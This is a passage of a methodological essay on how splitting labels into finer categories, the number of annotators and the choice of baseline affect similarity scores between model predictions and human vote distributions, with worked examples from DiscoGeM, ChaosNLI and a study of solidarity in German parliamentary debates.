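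The proof does apply, on average, to the baseline of ten random votes per item in Costa and Kosseim's earlier study, because ten random coarse votes have the same probabilities as ten random fine votes merged into coarse labels. Apart from random variation, the baseline's distance could therefore only rise or stay the same as the labels became finer.

The proof also doesn't cover fine labels that don't nest within the coarse ones. Suppose the coarse labels are "pleasant" and "unpleasant" and one of the fine labels is "surprise". A surprise can be either, so adding up the fine votes doesn't give the coarse votes. If every annotator and the model choose "surprise", the fine score is 1, but the coarse score could be much lower.

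Nested labels can still mix levels of detail. Barrett and colleagues let annotators repeat the main class as the fine label, so one annotator could choose "science" and another "astronomy". They would count as disagreeing on the fine labels, even though "astronomy" only adds detail to "science". The proof still holds because both votes count as science at the coarse level, but part of the lost similarity may reflect how specific annotators chose to be.

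It also matters whether people voted once or separately at each level. In DiscoGeM, an annotator's single choice of connecting word fixed their label at every level, so the votes for finer labels add up exactly to the votes for the coarser label above them. If annotators answer a separate question at each level, their votes might not add up this way. Asked for a division, all three annotators of the widow sentence might choose customs, which belongs to social sciences. Asked only for a main class, they might split between psychology, social sciences and arts, as they did in the earlier example. A model that predicted "customs" and "social sciences" would then score 1 on the fine question and 0.33 on the coarse one. In Li and colleagues' study of rating scales, students rated each item separately on every scale, so a steady decline in scores wasn't guaranteed there either.

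Dropping a label, unlike merging labels, can lower the score. Suppose annotators split 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 over three labels and a model predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which scores 0.90. If a researcher drops the last label and rescales the rest to sum to 1, the score falls to about 0.88, because the model had that label exactly right.

Costa and Kosseim's model did worse on DiscoGeM 2.0 than on the original collection, which they attribute to a longer list of labels, with 17 at the middle level instead of 14. That can't be the whole explanation, because the distance was also higher at the coarsest level (0.331 against 0.302), where both versions have four labels.

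### Do real predictions add up?

In Costa and Kosseim's models, the fine probabilities don't have to add up to the coarse ones. This is true even in the follow-up version, where the finer outputs receive the coarse predictions but can depart from them.

Costa and Kosseim found that mismatches involving "cause" occurred mostly when the model predicted "cause" but not the coarse label it belongs to. Only 62% of the model's "cause" predictions had a matching coarse label, but when the model chose that coarse label, its middle-level label matched 99% of the time. When the model chose the coarse label "expansion", its middle-level label matched 71% of the time.

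Costa and Kosseim suggest that some labels are hard to tell apart and that the model favours the common ones. But predictions that add up perfectly could produce the same pattern, as in the earlier example of split votes. "Cause" shares its coarse label with "condition" and "purpose", neither of which was the most popular label for any passage. "Expansion" divides into six labels, so it can be the most popular coarse label even if none of the six is the most popular at the middle level. The low match rates therefore don't prove that the underlying probabilities fail to add up.

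Training on majority labels can teach models to give conflicting answers. Suppose Barrett and colleagues' three annotators chose astronomy, physics and painting for a sentence. With 10 topics, the majority label is science, which covers both astronomy and physics. With 100 topics, the three labels tie, and the one listed first wins. If that is painting, the 10-topic model learns that the sentence is about science and the 100-topic model learns that it is about painting. About 10% of items became ties when the topics were split. If the order of the labels was arbitrary, at most a third of those, or roughly 3% of all items, would have conflicting targets.

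The proof shows that if a model's fine-label predictions sum to its coarse-label predictions, its distributional similarity on an item can't be lower with coarse labels than with fine ones. A single item where it is lower therefore proves that the predictions don't sum this way. Average scores are a weaker check, because many ordinary items can mask a few like this.

Researchers who classify images build consistency between label levels into their models. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) uses separate outputs for fine and coarse labels and adds a mechanism to keep them consistent. *Cross-Hierarchical Bidirectional Consistency Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (2025) adds up a model's fine probabilities and compares the totals with its coarse predictions. It also expands the coarse predictions to the fine level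 and compares them with the fine predictions. These comparisons use only the model's own predictions, so they don't measure how well it matches annotators.

### The missing test

A similar calculation would show how much of the reported fall comes from splitting. A researcher would add up the model's predictions for the fine labels within each coarse label, then score the totals against the annotators' coarse votes. This requires no new labels or training, only the saved predictions. Barrett and colleagues, like Costa and Kosseim, instead report scores for predictions their models made directly at each level.

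Yung and colleagues' model trained on vote shares had a similarity of 0.73 with 5 labels and 0.56 with 17, a fall of 0.17. Adding the 17-label predictions up into 5 labels and scoring them again would help show how much of that fall comes from splitting the labels. The proof guarantees only that this score would be at least 0.56.

Suppose the 17-label model's predictions scored 0.70 when merged into the 5 coarse labels. Then 0.14 of the fall would come from misplaced probability within the coarse labels, such as votes for one kind of expansion going to another. The other 0.03 would come from the 17-label model being worse than the 5-label model at the coarse distinctions. If the merged predictions scored 0.60 instead, only 0.04 would come from within the coarse labels, and 0.13 would come from worse coarse distinctions. A score above 0.73 would mean that training on fine labels had improved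 the coarse predictions.

The test would be even more useful for the model with annotator profiles, whose similarity fell from 0.82 with 5 labels to 0.41 with 17. If its 17-label predictions scored close to 0.82 when added up into the 5 coarser labels, a researcher could train it once on 17 labels and still use it for coarse questions. A score close to 0.41 would mean that training on the finer labels had made the model worse at predicting the coarser ones.

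The test shows where the model misplaced probability, but not why. The model may have confused two fine labels, or it may have correctly predicted how a large group of annotators would vote and been scored against a few votes that happened to differ.

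## How much of the fall comes from having few annotators?

Even a model that predicts exactly how a very large group would vote usually scores below 1, because researchers compare its prediction with the votes of only a few annotators. The difference between those few votes and the large group's distribution is sampling noise. It tends to grow as labels become finer, so even this model's score can fall.

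### What a perfect model scores

Suppose 80% of a large group would label a sentence as science and 20% as arts, and a model predicts exactly those shares. If only three annotators label the sentence, they can't split 80–20, so the model never gets a perfect score.

| Votes for science | Probability | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.20 |

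These scores average 0.80 when weighted by their probabilities. If each label is split evenly in two, 40% of the group would choose astronomy, 40% physics, 10% painting and 10% music. The model predicts these shares perfectly too, but its average score with three annotators falls to 0.62. With more annotators, splitting the labels lowers the score less.

| Annotators | 2 labels | 4 labels | Fall |
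|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The perfect-model ceiling is the average score of a model that reports the true distribution, and it depends on how divided the large group is. If everyone in the group would choose astronomy, three votes match the true distribution exactly, and the ceiling is 1 however many labels there are. If the group spreads its votes evenly over 10 labels, three votes cover at most three of them, and the model gives each label only a tenth, so the score is at most 0.3. The ceiling is 0.27 because two votes sometimes fall on the same label. With 100 equally popular labels, it is 0.03.

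Labelling more sentences doesn't raise the ceiling, because losses on different sentences can't cancel out. A larger dataset only makes the average more stable.

Noise lowers an imperfect model's score less than a perfect model's. A model that predicts 60% science and 40% arts has a similarity of 0.80 to the true 80–20 split. With three annotators it averages 0.74, a drop of 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the perfect model. The drop is smaller because some samples of votes are less one-sided than the large group's and closer to the imperfect model's prediction.

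Researchers therefore can't correct a score by adding the perfect model's loss to it. On average, a model's similarity to the true distribution lies between its score against the votes and that score plus the sampling noise.

### A limit on the noise

Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, give a limit that holds for any true distribution. Halved to match distributional similarity, it is

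average sampling noise ≤ ½ √((K − 1) / n)

where K is the number of labels and n is the number of annotators, each drawn independently from the large group.

If a label's true share is p, its share of n votes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average absolute error in that share is never larger than this, so half the sum of the average errors over all labels is at most ½ Σ √(pₗ(1 − pₗ)/n). For a given number of labels K, this bound is largest when every label has a share of 1/K, and it then equals the limit above.

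*A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) proves a slightly looser version, with K in place of K − 1, and shows that the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the number of labels. Halving the noise takes four times as many annotators. With K − 1, going from 10 labels to 100 takes 11 times as many annotators to keep the limit the same.

The limit is useless when there are too few annotators for the number of labels, K. Sampling noise can't exceed 1, but the formula gives 1 or more once K − 1 reaches four times the number of annotators. This happens at 13 labels with three annotators and at 41 with ten.

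The formula is also too loose when a few labels get most of the votes. Suppose one label has a true share of 70% and another 99 labels divide the remaining 30% equally. With three annotators, the formula gives 2.87, but the actual noise averages 0.40. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) discusses a sharper limit that depends on the true distribution. It is the sum of all label shares below 1/n, plus half of √(p/n) for each remaining label, where p is that label's share. In this example it gives 0.54.

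Cohen and colleagues also derive a limit that can be calculated from the votes alone. It is the sum of √(share/n) over the labels that received any votes, where share is the label's fraction of the votes and n is the number of votes. The limit holds on average over repeated samples, but with three votes it is 0.58 if they are unanimous, 0.80 if they split two to one and 1 if all three differ. It is therefore not very informative for a dataset with three votes per item.

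### The votes that datasets provide

The datasets with the most labels tend to have the fewest votes. The last column below shows the lowest ceiling that the general limit allows. The counts for the Dewey topics include "no topic".

| Dataset | Labels | Votes per item | Votes per label | Ceiling is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3 | 100 | 33 | 0.93 |
| DiscoGeM, coarse | 5 | about 10 | 2 | 0.68 |
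| DiscoGeM, middle level | 17 | about 10 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| GoEmotions | 28 | 3 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | no guarantee |
| Dewey main classes | 11 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Dewey divisions | 101 | 3 | 0.03 | no guarantee |

To guarantee the same ceiling as ChaosNLI, researchers would need 800 annotators per passage for DiscoGeM's 17 labels and 5,000 per sentence for the Dewey divisions. Fewer would be enough in practice, because people rarely spread their votes evenly over every label.

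*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new votes on each of 3,113 natural language inference items whose majority label had only three of the five original votes. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from the other.

In one item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose "follows" and two chose "neither". Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neither". A model that predicted the 93–7 split exactly would score 0.47 against the original five votes. Five people picked at random from the new group would cast three or more votes for "follows" only about 3 times in 1,000. Nie and colleagues selected items with close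 votes from about 10,000 per source, so they would have found some splits this unlikely by chance, but differences between the two groups of annotators may also have contributed.

Five annotators can agree on an item that a larger group would disagree on. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 votes on each of 100 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of these items was about 40% of the average for the contested items from the same source.

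*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared small groups of annotators with ChaosNLI's 100 votes on each of 341 items. The four annotators from VariErr NLI and the original five both had an average similarity of about 0.70 to the larger group. Llama3 (0.72) and GPT-4o (0.71) came slightly closer without seeing any human labels. The small groups weren't random samples of the larger one, so sampling noise may not explain the whole gap.

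With 100 votes and three labels, noise can't explain most of a model's error. The recalibrated classifier in Baan and colleagues' study averaged 0.78 on ChaosNLI items. Noise lowers the score by at most 0.07 on average, so the classifier's similarity to the true distributions was between about 0.78 and 0.85.

The effect of having few annotators is less clear for DiscoGeM, where the similarity of Yung and colleagues' vote-share model fell by 0.17 when the number of labels rose from 5 to 17. Suppose a passage's true distribution gives 30% to one fine label, 20% to another and 10% to each of five more, and that these merge into coarse labels with 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. With ten annotators, a perfect model would average 0.81 on the coarse labels and 0.72 on the fine ones. That fall of 0.09 is about half of the fall in DiscoGeM. The distribution is invented, and an imperfect model would lose less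 to noise, but with only ten votes the noise is clearly too large to ignore.

### When a false answer scores higher

When there are few votes, a wrong prediction can also score better than the true distribution. With one annotator, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the label the large group chooses most often, as in the earlier example with an 80–20 split.

With three annotators, the highest-scoring prediction is less extreme but can still differ from the true shares. Suppose the true shares are 50% arts, 30% social sciences and 20% psychology. A model that predicts these shares scores 0.670 on average, while one that predicts two thirds arts, one third social sciences and no psychology scores 0.677.

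Han and colleagues note that the median minimises average absolute error, while the mean minimises average squared error. Psychology has a mean share of 20%, but its median is zero because three annotators give it no votes 51% of the time. The median for social sciences is one vote, and the median for arts can be either one or two votes. If we use two for arts, the three medians add up to three votes, or a total share of 1, so no other prediction has a higher average score.

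A long list of rare labels can make this problem much worse. Suppose 40% of the large group would choose one topic, and the other 60% would divide equally among 60 topics. With three annotators, the true distribution scores 0.30 on average, while a model that gives the common topic 100% scores 0.40, so comparing scores would favour the model that ignores all the rare topics. The perfect-model ceiling is therefore the true distribution's average score, and a model can sometimes score higher.

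The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same weakness. With one annotator and a true 80–20 split, a model that predicts 80–20 has an average divergence of 0.208, while one that predicts 90–10 has a better average of 0.193.

### Proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because the true probabilities get the best average score. Cross-entropy and the soft Brier score are strictly proper, meaning that no other prediction does as well on average, however few annotators vote.

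Because cross-entropy penalizes each vote separately, its average for a given prediction depends only on the true shares, not on the number of annotators. KL divergence always ranks models in the same order as cross-entropy, so it favours the same prediction.

The average soft Brier score has two parts:

average soft Brier score = Σ (pₗ − yₗ)² + (1 − Σ pₗ²) / n

The first part is the model's error against the true shares, pₗ, and the second is sampling noise. The model's predictions don't affect the second part, so predicting the true shares gives the best average score. In the example with three annotators, predicting the true shares scores 0.207 and the false prediction scores 0.276, where lower is better.

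With n votes per item, the noise in the soft Brier score is always less than 1/n, whatever the number of labels. Researchers can also estimate this noise from the votes and subtract it. For each item with at least two votes, they subtract the sum of the squared vote shares from 1 and divide the result by n − 1. Averaged over many items, this estimate matches the noise, even when the true distributions are unknown. Distributional similarity has no equally exact correction, because its absolute differences don't separate into a model part and a noise part.

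In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same formula to express a model's error as a number of human votes. They combined the answers of 32 language models on three ChaosNLI tasks, one of which has two labels instead of three. Measured against the 100-vote distributions, the combined answers had the same squared error as 2.3 to 3.8 random human votes. The 100 votes only estimate the true distribution, but their noise is small compared with this error.

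As described earlier, cross-entropy can still be infinite, and the soft Brier score can still improve when labels split even if the model has learned nothing new. A study of label granularity could report the soft Brier score alongside distributional similarity, but not simply in place of it.

### How many votes are enough?

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested how many votes per item a model needs to learn from. Kohli trained DeBERTa on 2,179 ChaosNLI items, using the vote shares of 3 to 100 annotators per item, and tested it against all 100 votes on 467 other items. Each result averages 25 runs, with five random choices of annotators for each of five versions of the model. Training on 100 votes improves on training on majority labels, and the percentages show how much of that improvement remains with fewer annotators.

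| Votes per training item | KL divergence | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

About 10 annotators were nearly enough for KL divergence, while entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the most common label, and a few votes are enough to estimate that label's share fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares. The entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes, compared with 0.85 for 20 votes.

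A second test used conversations that people had judged safe or unsafe. Three votes again gave more of the improvement in KL divergence (90%) than in entropy correlation (62%). Kohli leaves open whether the same numbers apply to tasks with more labels.

These figures don't show how many votes researchers need for scoring. A model can learn from three votes per item because it combines evidence from thousands of items, so much of the noise averages out. The noise in the votes used for scoring doesn't average out in the same way.

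Another of Kohli's tests gives a rough idea of this effect. When the model learned from 80 annotators and Kohli scored it against the other 20, its KL divergence was 0.171, compared with 0.136 in the main test against 100. Training on 80 votes instead of 100 should make almost no difference, so most of the increase probably comes from scoring against fewer votes. With three labels and natural logarithms, sampling noise adds roughly 1/n to KL divergence, which is 0.05 for 20 votes and 0.01 for 100. The expected increase is therefore about 0.04, close to the observed 0.035.

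*Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) measured the noise in the votes directly. It had 1,000 labels for each example, drew workers at random one at a time, and compared their combined votes with the full distribution. About 20 workers gave a good estimate of that distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

The number of annotators needed also depends on what researchers want to find out. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more votes per item to get reproducible results. The cheapest reliable design almost always had more than 10 votes per item, and measures that were more sensitive to the full distribution did better with more votes per item.

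Estimates of how many annotators are needed can be too low if they ignore the habits of individual annotators. If one strict annotator labels hundreds of items, their votes push the results in the same direction each time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each annotator's behavior across items raised the best number of annotators from 40 to 100 in one test on conversational safety.

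### Simulating the ceiling

Researchers can estimate the ceiling for their own dataset by simulation. For each item, they take an estimate of the true distribution, draw as many random votes from it as the item received, and score the estimate against those votes. Repeating this many times and averaging over all items gives the ceiling for the fine labels. To get the coarse ceiling, they combine the estimates and the simulated votes into coarse labels and score them the same way. The difference between the two ceilings is how far a perfect model's score would fall from coarse to fine labels.

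Nobody knows the true distribution. The simplest substitute is the observed vote shares, but these make people look more united than they are. If three annotators agree, every simulated vote will agree too, even if a fifth of a large group would have chosen another label. In the earlier example with three annotators, this method gives average ceilings of 0.91 with two labels and 0.80 with four, when the correct figures are 0.80 and 0.62. The estimated fall is therefore 0.10 instead of 0.17.

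Another approach is to simulate from many plausible distributions. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate them with a Dirichlet model, which adds one imaginary vote to each label before counting the real votes. The plausible distributions vary more when there are fewer real votes.

Imaginary votes work poorly with long lists of labels. If three annotators all choose astronomy from 100 labels, adding one vote to each label gives astronomy an estimated share of 4%. Adding a hundredth of a vote to each label gives it 75%. With three real votes, the choice of imaginary votes largely determines the ceiling, so researchers would need to report results for several choices.

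Pooling votes from similar items can provide more information. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) pools votes by assuming that items fall into groups whose members share the same true distribution, so the estimated ceiling is only as accurate as the grouping. Researchers can avoid this assumption by collecting 100 votes per item on a small random sample. They can then draw three or ten of those votes at a time to see how much the score falls.

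Researchers can also test a model without estimating the true distribution. They simulate votes from the model's own predictions to find what it would score if those predictions were exactly right. A model that predicts 80–20 on every sentence should average about 0.80 against three votes. If it actually averages 0.70 over a large dataset, independent sampling noise can't explain the gap. However, a score of 0.80 wouldn't prove that the model is right, because the model would get the same score if every annotator always chose the more likely label.

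## Does the model fall further than people and chance do?

In Kostikova and colleagues' study of German parliamentary debates, the similarity between language models and annotators fell from 0.68 with four labels to 0.51 with ten. The similarity between two groups of annotators fell further, from 0.81 to 0.55, and the score of predictions shuffled across passages fell from 0.41 to 0.25. A raw score is hard to judge without these two reference points, and both change with the number of labels.

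### What counts as chance

A chance baseline ignores the item being labeled. Researchers can build one in several ways, and splitting labels affects each differently. Suppose annotators are always unanimous, 60% of passages get the label "none", and the rest are spread evenly over nine topics. The coarse label set merges the nine topics into one label.

| Chance baseline | 2 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
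| Equal probability for every label | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Overall label frequencies | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| "None" every time | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A model that scores 0.50 on the ten labels is far above chance by the first method and below it by the third.

*SimBench*, the test of how well language models predict groups of people's answers, uses the first method:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance)

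Both distances are total variation distances. The denominator is averaged over the dataset because it would otherwise be zero for any question where people's answers were exactly uniform. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, closing about 41% of the gap between a uniform guess and a perfect match. Ten models scored below 0, which is worse than a uniform guess.

A score of 100 on this scale requires a perfect match. That is a reasonable target for *SimBench*, which selects datasets with many participants, so a second group of similar people should come close to it. It is much less reasonable when each item has three or ten votes. The human baseline, the score one group of annotators gets against another on the same items, then gives a more realistic target. Using both baselines gives a rescaled score:

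rescaled score = (model − chance) / (human − chance)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it matches the annotators as closely as other people do. Scores above 1 are possible because a group of people is not the best possible predictor.

### People agree less when there are more categories

The human baseline usually falls too as labels become finer. In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, Bayerl and Paul (2011) combined 346 agreement rates from 96 studies. Annotators in those studies chose the meaning of a word in context, transcribed speech sounds, or marked features such as intonation. Agreement averaged 81% but ranged from 13% to 100%.

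Studies with more categories reported lower agreement. Agreement was 0.28 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in the number of categories, so the number of categories explained about 8% of the variation in agreement. The pattern held within each of the three kinds of task, with falls of 0.29, 0.21 and 0.22. One table in the paper swaps the overall figure with the one for the number of annotators, 0.09, but the number of agreement rates behind each figure supports the version in the text.

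These were raw percentages, and people who guess agree less often when there are more categories. Bayerl and Paul couldn't separate this effect from the greater difficulty of fine distinctions, though they were confident that difficulty played some part. The studies also differed in other ways, including how much training annotators received. Those with intensive training agreed 86% of the time, compared with 70% for those with none, so a human baseline depends on the annotators' training.

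Neighbouring categories can also make people misapply the instructions. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave annotators long written definitions of harmful content and asked them to judge each category separately. Some annotators instead picked only the best category, for example marking a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime when both applied. Three annotators were not unanimous on non-violent crime in 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three language models given the same definition. But models that agree with one another don't necessarily match people, and the researchers treated the written definition as the authority.

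The parliamentary study gives cleaner evidence because it compares the same annotators' votes at two levels of detail and corrects for chance. Kappa fell from 0.62 with four labels to 0.42 with ten in the first batch of passages, and from 0.47 to 0.37 in a second batch of older speeches. Agreement among the annotators of Barrett and colleagues' topics fell similarly.

### Solidarity in the German parliament

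Each passage in Kostikova and colleagues' study was a sentence that mentioned migrants, plus the three sentences before it and the three after. Five trained student assistants labelled 1,428 passages, and four of them labelled another 756.

The ten fine labels merge into four coarse ones: solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed and none. Solidarity and anti-solidarity each have four fine labels, which differ by the speaker's reasoning. Group-based arguments concern who belongs to the community, compassionate ones concern need, exchange-based ones concern contributions and costs, and empathic ones concern cultural difference. For example, a speaker who says that an export economy needs skilled immigrants expresses exchange-based solidarity, while one who complains that many immigrants lack qualifications expresses exchange-based anti-solidarity.

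The comparison of distributions used passages with at least three human labels. The ensemble's distribution combined one vote each from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5 and gpt-oss-120B, while each single model's distribution put 100% on the label it chose. For the human baseline, the researchers randomly split the annotators into two groups and averaged the distance between the two groups' label distributions over ten splits. The shuffled predictions served as the chance baseline.

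The study reports total variation distances. The similarities and rescaled scores below follow from them.

| | Distance, 4 labels | Distance, 10 labels | Similarity, 4 labels | Similarity, 10 labels | Rescaled, 4 labels | Rescaled, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
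| gpt-oss-120B | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Shuffled predictions | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

People's similarity to one another fell by 0.26, more than any model's similarity to the annotators did. The ensemble's similarity to the annotators fell by only 0.17, about as much as the shuffled predictions' did, so its standing relative to people improved from 0.68 to 0.87. GPT-5's similarity fell by 0.24, nearly as much as people's, and its standing slipped from 0.65 to 0.60.

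The three open models in the ensemble first chose a coarse label and then, if it was solidarity or anti-solidarity, one of its four kinds. Their coarse labels are therefore the same in both scorings, so the ensemble's whole fall of 0.17 comes from confusing kinds of solidarity with one another, or kinds of anti-solidarity.

People often disagree about the same distinctions. When the other annotators' consensus was group-based solidarity, the remaining annotator chose compassionate solidarity 18% of the time. A speech can appeal to both belonging and need, and an annotator who has to pick one may reasonably pick either.

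### Why the ensemble gained and GPT-5 did not

GPT-5's small loss is uncertain. Rounding alone could account for it, because the published distances have only two decimal places. The study also reports Jensen-Shannon divergences, and on that measure GPT-5's rescaled score rises slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65. The ensemble's gain is too large for rounding to explain and appears on both measures. On the divergence, its score rises from 0.71 to 0.88.

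The ensemble can divide its votes among up to three labels, while GPT-5 had to choose one. That restriction lowers the score more with ten labels, because annotators split more often. The ensemble's three members had an average similarity of 0.61 with four labels and 0.42 with ten. Combining their votes added 0.07 with four labels and 0.09 with ten. The gap between people and chance shrank from 0.40 to 0.30, so the benefit of combining grew from 18% of that gap to 30%. This explains about 0.12 of the 0.19 rise in the ensemble's rescaled score. The rest comes from its members, whose average rescaled score rose from 0.49 to 0.57.

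Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. The ensemble's lead over single models is weak evidence for this, because the average of several predictions is always at least as similar to the human labels as its members are on average, even if the models disagree about passages on which people are unanimous. Correlating the entropy of the models' votes with that of the annotators' votes would test the claim more directly.

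GPT-5 might also have done better if it had been allowed to express uncertainty. Its score is based on a single answer per passage, so it doesn't measure whether the model could have predicted how the annotators would split between labels.

### Small groups make people look worse

Splitting the annotators makes the human baseline noisier than the model's score. The model's score uses all the votes on a passage, but the human baseline compares about half the annotators with the rest. With four annotators, it compares two people with two others.

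The earlier example with three annotators shows how much this can matter. In a very large group, 80% would choose science and 20% arts. With four labels, each share splits evenly in two. The table gives the average similarities when votes are independent.

| Comparison | 2 labels | 4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators against another two | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Four annotators against another four | 0.79 | 0.59 |
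| Perfect model against two annotators | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Perfect model against four annotators | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Using groups of two annotators instead of four lowers the human baseline by 0.06 with two labels and by 0.12 with four labels. A model that is scored against all four votes therefore gets an unfair advantage, which is larger with finer labels.

Doubling the size of both groups cuts the distance between them by about 23% at either level. If the same applied to the parliamentary annotators, the distance between people would be about 0.15 with four labels and 0.35 with ten. The ensemble's rescaled scores would then be 0.61 with four labels and 0.65 with ten, while GPT-5's would fall from 0.59 to 0.45. These figures are rough, because the number of votes varied and real annotators have habits that don't average out like random noise, but they show that group size alone could produce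 most of the ensemble's apparent improvement.

The chance baseline may also favour the models, because shuffling their predictions may set it too low, especially with fine labels. Giving every passage the models' average distribution can never score lower than shuffling, and it can score much higher where annotators disagree. For example, if four annotators choose four different labels out of ten, a uniform guess scores 0.40, while a single label picked at random averages 0.10. If the right baseline for ten labels were 0.35 instead of 0.25, GPT-5's rescaled score would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, and the ensemble's from 0.87 to 0.80.

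A fairer design gives the model and people the same target. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, with the extra person going to the first group when the number is odd. The first group's votes serve as the human prediction, and the second group's votes are the target for both that prediction and the model's. In the example above, this would cut the perfect model's lead over people from about 0.1 to 0.01 with two labels, and from about 0.2 to 0.08 with four. Some lead remains because two people's votes are still a noisy estimate of what a large group thinks.

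### Why the discourse data seem to disagree

DiscoGeM, the collection of passages with unstated links, appears to show the opposite pattern. Costa and Kosseim's model beat the baseline of ten random votes by less as the labels became finer. Its Jensen-Shannon distance was 42% smaller than the baseline's with 4 labels, 30% smaller with 14, and 27% smaller with 22. For the version trained with cross-entropy, the figures were 38%, 11% and 11%.

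This calculation has the same form as the *SimBench* score. It measures how much of the distance between chance and a perfect match the model has closed, and it does not adjust for people finding the fine labels harder. Applying it to the total variation distances from the parliamentary study gives the same downward trend for both people and models.

| Distance closed between chance and a perfect match | 4 labels | 10 labels |
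|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 40% |
| Ensemble | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 24% |

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. With ten labels, the ensemble closed a smaller share of the distance to a perfect match, but people's share shrank even more. Costa and Kosseim report no human baseline, so their results can't show whether their model got worse relative to people or only relative to a perfect match.

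The missing human baseline could change the conclusion. The model's lead over chance shrank by 13%, from 0.220 with 4 labels to 0.191 with 22. If people's lead over chance also shrank by 13%, the model's rescaled score would stay the same, and if people's lead shrank by more, it would rise. We can't tell which is likelier from the parliamentary data, where people's lead shrank by 25% on total variation distance but only 3% on Jensen-Shannon divergence. DiscoGeM has ten votes per passage, so two groups of five could be compared, with less noise than in the parliamentary comparison.

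The models' methods also differ. The discourse model learned from DiscoGeM's vote shares, with a training method that may have favoured the coarse labels. The parliamentary models used written instructions and a few examples, and assigned the coarse label first. Even with a human baseline for both studies, a difference between their results might reflect these methods as much as the labels.

### The model as one more annotator

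Another approach holds out one annotator at a time and tests whether a model could replace that person. Kostikova and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the consensus of the others, using macro-F1. On the test passages from the first batch, people's scores fell from 0.78 with four labels to 0.48 with ten, while GPT-5's scores against the majority label fell from 0.71 to 0.50. On the second, older batch, people's scores fell from 0.58 to 0.30 and GPT-5's from 0.58 to 0.34.

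People's scores again fell further than the model's. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than people on the fine labels, though its single answers scored well below the human baseline for distributions. The comparison slightly favors the model, because it is scored against the consensus of all the annotators, while each person is scored against the consensus of the others, which is less stable.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether replacing a person with a language model changes the agreement within a group of annotators. They replaced each annotator in turn, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and tested whether the change stayed within a set limit. On film ratings it did, with a p-value of 0.004, where a low value supports equivalence. On PolitiFact, a dataset about the truth of political statements,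 the p-value was 0.155, so they couldn't establish equivalence, though this doesn't prove that the model behaved differently from people.

This test can become easier to pass as human agreement falls. Suppose three annotators have an alpha of 0.60 and a random guesser replaces one of them. Only one of the three pairs still consists of two careful annotators, so alpha drops to about 0.20, a change of 0.40. If alpha had started at 0.15, as it might with very fine labels, the change would be only 0.10. A random guesser could then pass a test that sets a fixed limit on the drop.

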